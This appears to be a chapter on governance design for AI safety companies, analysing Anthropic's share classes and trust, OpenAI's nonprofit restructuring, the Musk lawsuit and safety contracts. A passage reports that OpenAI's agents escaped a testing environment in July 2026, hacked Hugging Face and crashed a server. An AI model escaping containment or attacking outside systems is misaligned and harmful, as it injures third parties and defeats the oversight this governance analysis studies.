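Anthropic's listing changed the balance between its trustees and founders. The company described its structure as "novel" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The company has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
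| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of Class T directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | None |
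| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

"General matters" include the election of every director outside Class T. New stock doesn't dilute Class F's voting power. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, each share would carry half as much of the vote and Founder LLC would still have 50.1 percent. Class N keeps large partners from gaining votes along with their stakes, although most of it turns into Class A if they sell to an unaffiliated buyer.

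Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, and a majority decides. If there is no majority, Lichtenberg reports, the share follows the split among the public's Class A votes. Suppose a buyer bids for the company, three founders want to accept, three want to refuse and the seventh abstains. If Class A holders favor the bid by 70 to 30, Founder LLC's votes divide in the same proportion and the stockholders approve the bid. One undecided founder would have returned the company to the market, at just the moment when the founders disagreed about what the mission required. (The board would still have to recommend the deal.)

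Class F disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If a majority means a majority of those who remain, two people could direct 50.1 percent of the votes after four of the seven founders had left. Class T has no expiry date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the S-1 closely, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but he thinks that will happen well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world. If he is right, the trustees will get their fullest powers after the decisions they were meant to judge have been made.

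### The seventh director and the vote to overrule

Anthropic wrote on the cover of its S-1 that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board, but its authority over one of those directors is limited. The trustees elect three of the seven directors directly and other stockholders elect three, according to the Associated Press story in Boston 25 News. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

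Other accounts fit this one. Mowshowitz also wrote that one of the trust's seats was "trickier" than the rest, and Financial Express reported that Anthropic would use an exemption from Nasdaq's rules so that its nominating committee need not be entirely independent. So the trust's majority seems to depend on a director the founders can reject. The trustees can block a candidate but can't install one on their own.

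The trust seems to have less control over the board than it did before the listing. In early October, by loops' count, the trust had four of the seven seats, the common stockholders had two, which Dario and Daniela Amodei filled, and the investors' preferred stock elected one. Founder LLC now has the votes to decide three seats, and the founders probably have a veto over a fourth. But the private Voting Agreement may already have limited the trustees' choice, in which case the listing changed less than it seems.

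The other disputed point is what it would take to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders do so together with the employees, which is plausible because one way of reaching the old supermajority also depended on the founders' stock. Class F alone can win any vote that needs a bare majority, so if the founders also need the employees, the rule must require either more than 50.1 percent of the vote or a separate vote of Class E. The cover does not give the required share, which is the most important unknown in the whole structure. A simple majority of Class E would be a weak safeguard at a company where the staff admire the founders, whereas 85 percent would be hard to reach in almost any dispute.

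According to Mowshowitz, employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most say to the people who have given up the most money, which is probably better than basing votes on ordinary stock. But it doesn't make them disinterested, because an employee who has pledged $10 million in shares to fight malaria still has a good reason to want the share price to rise.

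### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a new model next week. Some safety staff have found that it helps attackers break into hospital networks, and they think the planned safeguards are too weak. The company's published safety policy might call for a delay, but the managers believe they have complied with it.

The trustees can't block the release themselves, but they could ask for the test results and advise the board. The two notice rights described above wouldn't obviously apply, because the company would be selling access to the model rather than transferring it. The trustees also can't fire the chief executive. A spokesperson said so in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus.

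Four of the board's seven directors are enough to halt the release and replace the chief executive, so the trust's three directors and the seventh director can do both if they agree. The founders could replace the three directors they elect, but the other four would still be a majority. The founders couldn't easily remove the seventh director either, since that seems to require the trust's agreement as well as the committee's. To reverse the decision, they would have to change the trust itself, which would take the employees' votes if Mowshowitz is right.

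If the seventh director sides with the managers, the release goes ahead. The trustees could replace any of their own three directors who had wavered, but they would still have only three votes. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, made a similar point in Boston 25 News, saying that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them and might not be able to remove a majority.

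An empty seat also favors the managers, because a motion to stop the release would fail on a three–three vote and their decision would stand. Under the certificate in force in October, the chief executive could even break a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

Public investors could do very little to stop the release. Even if all of them opposed it, they would have less than half the votes, and a lawsuit over the directors' balancing duty would probably come too late. Anthropic could still withdraw the model afterwards, because its customers use it on computers that the company controls or can cut off. But it couldn't take back a copy it had given to someone else, so the notice before a transfer is more useful than it first appears.

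People who know the design have disagreed about whether Anthropic's board could suddenly dismiss its chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Given the powers described here, she seems closer to right. Four directors can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, as boards can at most companies, and a trust meant for emergencies would be of little use if they couldn't.

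### Whether choosing directors is enough

In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. The trustees have still never publicly used their power against management.

Anthropic's design suggests that trustees can have influence without a public confrontation. The company never expected them to intervene in ordinary business, and wanted them to concentrate on rare events with very large consequences. They use their power to choose directors each time they fill a seat. A director whom the trustees appointed and could remove may raise an objection early enough to avoid a public fight. Majority owners of ordinary companies also have power over directors, even though they seldom remove them publicly.

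But a useless trust would look just as quiet. Whom the trustees have chosen as directors, and how promptly, is better evidence. According to loops, their directors in October were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. All three have the standing to contradict a chief executive, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. The trustees themselves have changed in a similar way. The first five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center to study how to keep AI systems under control. Lichtenberg's list for October 2026 has the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather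 than for AI safety. Such a body may be enough to stop a reckless sale, but it is less reassuring in a dispute over whether a particular model is dangerous.

The trustees' record on speed is worse. Anthropic planned for the trust to elect its first director in September 2023 but didn't announce that director, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Two of the original trustees left around the same time, and Stein-Perlman complained that summer that nobody had replaced them. Kreps resigned from the board in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7. During those five months, the trustees were entitled to a majority but had only three of the six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

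Trustees whose main power is to fill board seats have little excuse for leaving one empty. Founders who create a similar share could write the certificate of incorporation so that the trust's remaining directors cast the missing vote until the trustees fill the seat, since Delaware lets companies give some directors more votes than others.

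## The case for control by a charity under public supervision

Anthropic's trustees left a board seat empty for five months, and the public had no way to make them fill it. The attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, supervises charities and can investigate their directors and take them to court without owning any shares.

Founders can put a safety company under this supervision by giving a nonprofit control of it. OpenAI has had this structure since 2019, and its history is the best evidence of how much pressure the structure can withstand.

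### Why a charitable purpose is hard to undo

A nonprofit has no stockholders, so nobody can buy a majority stake and vote to abandon its purpose. Its directors can hire, borrow and sell, but they hold its money, code and equipment for the purpose stated in its founding document. They can't transfer those assets to insiders or investors for less than they are worth. If the charity closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable use.

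This rule can stop a well-meant change of business that an ordinary company could make at one board meeting. In the 1970s Queen of Angels, a nonprofit hospital in Los Angeles, leased out its building and planned to spend part of the rent on clinics for the poor. The clinics were charitable too, but the founding document described a hospital, and in 1977 a California appeals court held that the corporation couldn't give up running one.

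Suppose the invented startup had been a nonprofit whose purpose was to test AI agents for dangerous behavior. Its directors might still have accepted the training contract, because charities can earn some money from other work. But they would have had trouble defending a decision to let the testing work end. Charity directors must pursue the charity's purpose, so abandoning it can be a breach of duty even if nobody voted to do so.

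A safety nonprofit may well have two state supervisors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's law also covers nonprofits formed elsewhere that do business or hold assets in the state, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025).

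The weakness is that both offices have limited attention, with thousands of charities to watch and plenty of other work. OpenAI was famous by the time they reviewed its plans, but they might never contact a twelve-person nonprofit that drifted from its mission.

### OpenAI's promises from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI's founders created it as a nonprofit in December 2015, with the specific purpose of funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". They agreed that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to open-source it, and that nobody would profit privately. This history comes from Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought over these promises. OpenAI's charitable purpose was legally binding from the start.

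The founders' assurances to each other had much less force. Musk, who gave about $38 million, wrote in September 2017 that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Sam Altman, now the chief executive, replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November another founder, Greg Brockman, wrote in his private notes that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later "then it was a lie". Musk apparently never got a signed agreement on what would happen to his money if OpenAI changed course.

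OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to later agreements.

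This promise was well drafted for a company whose business might change, because it applied no matter what OpenAI sold. But it was close to unenforceable, because no rival was a party to it and OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough for the promise to apply. An attorney general could at most have cited it as evidence of what the directors thought their mission required.

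OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. The nonprofit kept control but moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. The binding promises at that point were the nonprofit's charitable purpose and the investors' contracts, which capped their profits and left anything above the caps to the nonprofit. The parties to a contract can change it, so the caps would hold only if the nonprofit's board insisted on them.

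The caps were also very high. According to Gonzalez Rogers's order, the nonprofit would share in the leftover returns only after "north of $250 billion" had gone to others. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had a cap of $60 billion that grew by 20 percent a year from January 2025, a rate that would double it in about four years.

The 2019 transfer looks like the most consequential pivot in OpenAI's history, although the later ones drew more protest. Afterwards the charity legally controlled a business but had no staff or technology of its own. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within days. The attorneys general did not start examining OpenAI's restructuring until 2024, five years after the transfer.

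In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless it converted to a more traditional for-profit without profit caps, according to Ebrahim in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. OpenAI's charitable purpose still applied, since a charity can't escape its duties by signing a contract with an investor. But keeping the old structure could leave OpenAI owing $6.6 billion.

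### What survived the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to step in, and OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions". By then the attorneys general of California and Delaware were pressing OpenAI to change the plan, and it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

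The final version took effect in October 2025, after both officials agreed not to object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a PBC. The main protections come from the California agreement and Delaware's statement.

| Subject | What the Foundation or the state kept | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About 26% of OpenAI Group's stock, then worth about $130 billion | New share sales can dilute it |
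| Directors | The sole power to appoint the company's directors, and a power to remove them, through Class N stock | Lasts only while the Foundation holds that stock |
| Safety and security questions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' money | OpenAI has not explained publicly which questions count |
| Safety and Security Committee | A Foundation committee can require safeguards and halt releases, even of models that pass OpenAI's own risk thresholds | Its members are part-time directors |
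| Major changes | The Foundation must approve a change of mission, a sale of the company or most new stock that can elect directors | Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The attorney general would have to go to court to stop the change |

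On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires directors to disregard stockholders' interests, which goes further than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance those interests against others. Any startup could adopt the same clause while its founders still control the vote, with or without a charity.

The notice period is more useful than it looks because California gets three weeks, can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and can treat an incomplete notice as if it had never arrived. By comparison, Anthropic's 2024 certificate gave its trustees five days' warning of a sale. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

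The Class N stock is a weaker point. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give it up. Doing so would probably count as a change of control and trigger the notice, but most of the board members deciding would also be directors of the company that wanted to be free of the Foundation's control. The agreement also describes the power to appoint directors as "sole" but doesn't use that word for the power to remove them, so other stockholders may be able to remove directors too.

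The 2018 Charter gained some legal weight. OpenAI Group has to publish it, and Delaware's statement adds that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. An attorney general could therefore sue if OpenAI deleted the promise to stop and assist. Getting a judge to order OpenAI to stop competing would be much harder, because the promise still depends on OpenAI's own judgments. A September 2026 audit by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) found the promise still on OpenAI's website but little sign of how the company regarded it.

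### What the charity gave up

Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported at the time that the regulators let OpenAI end the profit caps. The charity received ordinary stock in exchange. To illustrate this trade with simple arithmetic, we can assume that under the old system the first $250 billion of payouts would have gone to investors and employees, and everything after that to the charity.

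| Total eventually paid out | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

The real figures would differ because later investments had raised the threshold, new share sales will shrink the 26 percent, and the Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Still, the charity gave up most of its claim on enormous profits, which were the reason for having caps, in exchange for a better claim on moderate ones. OpenAI was already worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

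The nonprofit also lost its exclusive control. Before the restructuring, its board governed the whole business with a duty only to the mission. Now the mission has priority only on safety and security questions, and OpenAI Group's directors balance interests on everything else, as they would at any other PBC. The old structure also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, but the company can now sell it like any other product.

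The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's stock but still appoints every director. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, is therefore wrong to infer from its stake that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. His comparison with Health Net is stronger. When that California nonprofit became a for-profit insurer in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80 percent of its equity to a separate health foundation. OpenAI's investors already had contractual rights to much of its future profit, so an 80 percent stake may not have been possible, but the Foundation's 26 percent is far lower.

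### The missing word "safely"

Ebrahim also noticed that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in the form it files each year with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. In its form for 2022, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, the mission was to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". He took the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranked profit above safety.

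The change had almost no legal effect by itself. A charity's tax form only describes the mission set by its certificate of incorporation, and the California agreement preserves the mission as the certificate states it. The shorter wording also matches how OpenAI had described its mission elsewhere for years. The deletion is at most suggestive evidence of what OpenAI's leaders cared about.

Ebrahim makes a stronger related point, that boards are hard to hold accountable for safety when their mission doesn't mention it. On safety questions, OpenAI Group's directors are allowed to consider only whether AGI benefits all of humanity. A director who wanted to release a risky model could argue in good faith that humanity would benefit from having it sooner. Delaware's attorney general reads the mission as including "safe development and distribution", which would help in a dispute, but including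 the word "safe" in the mission itself would have helped more.

### Who can enforce a charity's promises

Musk sued in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust (a legal duty to use gifts for their intended purpose) and its leaders had enriched themselves. His requests to the court included undoing the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI (2025) answered that he had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce.

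In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that if Musk's donations had created a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip" toward him. Fortune (2025) took this as a strong hint that she would block the conversion in that case. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, was more skeptical and told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract can't control a nonprofit's choice to become a for-profit.

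In a January 2026 order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had standing to sue. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, because attorneys general couldn't police every charity alone. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over a professorship the donor had endowed on certain conditions. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue on the same basis, even though he had given much of his money through donor-advised funds, accounts that legally own the money and pass it on at the donor's suggestion.

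A gift to a charity creates a separate trust if it is for something specific, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on condition that OpenAI stay open-source and nonprofit. The judge thought the evidence could support either side and left the question for trial.

Musk's case against OpenAI produced no decision on whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury answered only the timing questions on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The ruling on donors' standing comes from a single trial judge.

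Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. The appeal that International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* described as under way in July is in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

A gradual pivot is especially hard for a donor to challenge in court. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he couldn't have known the full extent until 2023. A donor who sues at the first worrying step may have little evidence, but waiting for more may mean missing the deadline. California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust, so in principle the state could still have challenged the 2019 transfer after Musk's time had run out.

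### Real concessions or a bad bargain

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions ensuring that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a critic of the deal, counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

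Others thought the officials had bargained away what they had a duty to protect. Ebrahim blamed both attorneys general for letting OpenAI's board abandon its mission of safety. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

There is now some evidence against Weissman. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. But he was describing his own committee's work, and outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

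The committee faced its hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests didn't have to stop, according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped because the harm came from models OpenAI was still testing.

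The committee also seems understaffed. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business "ensures safety". If he meant this literally, he nearly reversed the roles the agreement gives them.

The Foundation did improve its board on September 9, 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, as its second director with no seat on the company's board. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. That criticism is fair about the numbers, but Christiano knows the technical subject far better than most corporate directors, which would make any dissent from him hard to ignore.

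Public supervisors have also taken legal action. Bonta's office investigated the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI, blaming an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on his claims.

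The suit is weaker evidence for charity law than it first seems. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could use against any business. It also names as a defendant the Foundation, the charity that was supposed to supervise the company. The 2025 agreement was supposed to make the company's senior staff available to Bonta's office every quarter, but he still complained that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" hid the extent of its violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

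The officials got a better deal than the plan they were reviewing, which would have left the nonprofit with money and little else. A charity with its own technology and staff would have been better still, but OpenAI had given those up in 2019. By 2025 a lawsuit might have won more or nothing at all. The attorneys general probably owed much of their bargaining power to the 2024 funding condition, since every month of review brought OpenAI closer to having to treat the money as debt.

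### Before a small nonprofit creates a for-profit arm

A small nonprofit can avoid OpenAI's biggest mistake by licensing its technology to the new company instead of transferring it. In the invented example, a charity could have owned the simulated offices and licensed them for safety testing only. The company would have had to ask the charity before renting them out for training, even if the rest of its drift was gradual. Investors will dislike a company that doesn't own its main asset, and some will refuse to fund it. The nonprofit is better off finding this out before a transfer, which is very hard to reverse.

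The charity also needs at least one employee of its own to oversee the company. Even a part-time employee who reports to the charity's board and can see the company's contracts would be more than OpenAI's Foundation appears to have had. Most of the charity's directors should have no seat on the company's board and no shares in the company. On a five-person board, that means three directors, who are much easier to find at the start than after the company has become valuable.

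The purpose clause is worth drafting carefully with a lawyer. "To test AI agents" could restrict the charity to that one activity, as happened to Queen of Angels, while "to benefit humanity" would allow almost anything. "To reduce serious harm from AI systems, including by testing them before release" would let the charity change its methods while keeping safety as its purpose.

Founders should refuse any investment that turns into debt unless the charity gives up control. Suppose the company raises $2 million on those terms and spends $200,000 a month. After ten months the money is gone. The charity's directors are still formally free to vote to keep control, but if they do, the company will face a debt it can't pay.

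Donors can protect themselves better than Musk did. A signed grant agreement can state what the money is for, what happens to it if the nonprofit restructures, and what the nonprofit must report to the donor each year. The yearly report matters because the time limit for suing may start when the donor should have noticed the change, even if they didn't.

Some nonprofits shouldn't create a company. A charity can charge for services that further its purpose, so a testing group can sell tests without having stockholders. But it can't sell shares to cover its losses. The hypothetical startup was losing $200,000 a month before the training contract. As a charity, it would have had to raise $2.4 million a year in donations or spend less.

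## The case for binding the company by contract

A startup that can't fund itself through donations and has nobody suitable to serve as a trustee can still sign a contract. It needs a few pages of text and one other party, who doesn't have to own shares or hold public office. The promise can also be exact, unlike a PBC director's duty to balance interests. For example, if a company promises never to sell training environments for hacking agents, any such sale is a breach.

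Anyone who signs a contract can sue over it, without owning 2 percent of the stock or persuading an attorney general to act. The usual remedy is damages, meaning money to cover the loss. If money would be inadequate, a court can grant an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it.

Money damages are a poor remedy for a broken safety promise, because the people a dangerous product harms have rarely signed the contract. If a company promises a funder that it won't train hacking agents and then does, the funder may lose nothing. The parties can't fix this by agreeing on an enormous fine, since US courts refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the loss they could foresee. Founders do better with a clause that provides for an injunction or takes away something the company needs.

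### Who can sue under each kind of agreement

Investors in a financing round usually sign a shared agreement with the company, and founders can add a safety promise to it alongside the protective provisions that investors want anyway. Any investor who signed could then ask for an injunction. But these agreements typically let the company and the holders of most of the preferred stock change the terms for everyone, so the other investors could outvote the one who cared about safety. A side letter, which is a separate agreement with a single investor, avoids this because only that investor and the company can change it. Many side letters end when the company lists or is sold, and founders would need to strike out that clause. (The Delaware Court of Chancery cast doubt on some promises to stockholders in a 2024 case about the investment bank Moelis. Legislators added section 122(18) to the Delaware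 Code that year to permit them.)

Customer terms that restrict use bind the customer rather than the company. The company can sue a customer that breaks them or cut off its access, but nobody can sue the company for waiving them. Such terms reduce misuse for as long as the company wants to enforce them. To bind itself, a startup could promise its customers that it will keep the restriction for everyone. A hospital that bought tests under that promise could cancel and claim a refund if the startup made an exception for an army.

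A grant or loan can require the company to repay the money if it breaks a promise, and the funder can sue for repayment. Similarly, when a private foundation invests in a business for charitable reasons, US tax rules require the business to agree to return any money it doesn't use for the charitable purpose. Suppose the invented startup had accepted $500,000 on condition that it never rent out its simulated offices for training. Breaking the condition would have cost it two and a half months of revenue from the training contract, which might have made the founders hesitate but probably wouldn't have stopped them.

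A technology licence that ended when the startup put the technology to a forbidden use would have hurt it much more. If a charity had licensed the simulated offices on those terms, the startup would have lost the right to use them on the day the training work began. The charity could also have sued for copyright infringement, for which a court can award damages set by statute even if the owner has lost no money. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways, a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence's conditions can count as infringement.

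Employment terms can protect staff who object. The company can promise not to make anyone sign away the right to criticize it, and to let an employee who resigns over a listed breach keep shares they would otherwise forfeit. The employee can sue for the shares or lost pay, both of which are easy to measure. Until 2024, OpenAI did roughly the opposite, using agreements that put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they wouldn't promise not to disparage the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that an outside ethics board could also take complaints from staff. Because the board would have a contract with the company, confidentiality would be less of a problem than with a journalist or a regulator.

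Covenants in a sale agreement are the buyer's promises about what it will do with the company. They are hard to enforce because the buyer ends up owning the company it made them to. The agreement can let the former stockholders sue after the sale closes, but they have already been paid and may struggle to show any loss, so someone else needs the right to enforce a covenant about safety.

### When both parties want to drop the promise

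The parties to a contract can change it whenever they all agree, even if the contract says they can't. A party can also waive a right, which means choosing not to enforce it, and may lose the right altogether by overlooking enough breaches. Suppose the startup had given its first investor a side letter banning training work. When the training offer arrived, the investor would have had to choose between the promise and the value of its shares, and most investors would have signed a waiver.

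The best remedy is to add a party with nothing to gain from a waiver. A small safety nonprofit that owns no shares could also sign the side letter, with a clause requiring its consent to any amendment. Signing is safer for the nonprofit than merely being named in the letter. A court may let an outsider enforce a contract meant to benefit it, but many standard forms exclude such claims, and the original parties can often change the deal before the outsider has relied on it. The nonprofit also needs a way to find out about a breach, such as a right to read the company's customer contracts once a year, and a promise from the company to pay the nonprofit's legal costs if it wins a claim.

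An advisory body without such rights can do little except resign. Schuett and colleagues report that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, quit after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them first. Google shut down an outside advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over some of its members.

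If a licence ends automatically when the company does something forbidden, nobody has to decide to sue. The owner could still grant a new licence, but only openly and in writing, whereas it can waive an ordinary promise by saying nothing.

Founders also have to plan for a sale. If a buyer acquires the company's shares, the company remains bound by its contracts, but the buyer can do the forbidden work through another of its businesses. If the buyer acquires only the assets, it can choose which contracts to take on and leave the safety promise with a company that has little else left. A careful contract would bar the company from selling its main technology unless the buyer makes the same promise for its whole corporate group and agrees to require it of any later buyer. This will put off some buyers and lower the price others will pay.

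### DeepMind's terms with Google

DeepMind, a London AI lab, had unusual bargaining power when Google bought it in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Its founders secured an ethics board and a ban on using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any AGI DeepMind built under the ethics board's control.

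Neither company published the agreement or the board's membership, so outsiders can't tell who had the right to sue. DeepMind's leaders apparently didn't think the agreement was enough, because they spent years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure closer to a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks without agreeing. By then DeepMind relied on Google for money and computing power, and its founders could no longer bargain by refusing to sell the company.

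In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its published AI principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and one of the people with most reason to insist on the 2014 ban, co-wrote the post making the case for the looser policy. It isn't publicly known whether the ban still applied.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI tried automatic termination when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft would have had no right to an AGI system, and OpenAI could have withheld it without suing anyone.

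The clause defined AGI vaguely, and OpenAI, which would decide whether the definition had been met, stood to gain from saying it had. It might have declared AGI to escape a costly deal rather than because the system was dangerous. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This test was easier to apply but had nothing to do with safety.

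The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025, as part of the deal that allowed OpenAI's restructuring. The new version required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, which dealt with the conflict of interest. But Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies announced that those payments would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

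The clause lost most of its force within about six months without anyone breaching it. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and the clause was an obvious thing to offer in exchange. If an outside nonprofit had held a veto over amendments, the companies would at least have had to persuade a party with nothing to gain from the trade.

### The board that Ben & Jerry's kept

The sale covenant with the longest record in court protects Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought for $326 million in 2000. The merger agreement gave an independent board primary responsibility for the company's social mission, while Unilever took charge of finance and operations. Most board members did not work for Unilever, so they could sue it without suing their own employer.

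In 2022 the board of Ben & Jerry's sued to stop Unilever from selling the Israeli business to a local licensee. A judge refused an injunction, and the two sides settled that December. In 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by blocking public statements about Gaza. Jerry Greenfield, one of the founders, resigned in 2025 and said the independence promised in the merger agreement was gone.

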